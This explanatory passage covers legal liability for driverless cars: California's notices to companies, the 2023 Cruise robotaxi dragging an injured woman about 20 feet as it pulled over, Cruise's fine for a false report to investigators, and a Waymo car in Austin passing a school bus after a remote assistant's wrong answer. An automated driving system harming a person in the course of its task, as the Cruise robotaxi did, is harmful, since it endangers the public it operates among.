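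Traffic law relied on having a driver to punish. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026 a state law has let officers issue a notice to the company instead. The company must report the notice to the state's motor vehicle department, which can restrict or withdraw its permit.

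In October 2023 a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report, not for the injury. Regulators also suspended its permits, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business. Removing the safety driver left Cruise more exposed than Uber had been, although much of the harm to the company came from its conduct after the accident.

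Remote assistants could be the next operators to take the blame for an automated system's failures. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after an assistant wrongly answered that the bus's warning signals were not active, according to a preliminary federal report. The assistant made the mistake, but Waymo had chosen to let one remote worker's answer send the car past the bus. In California, a police notice for the same offence would go to the company.
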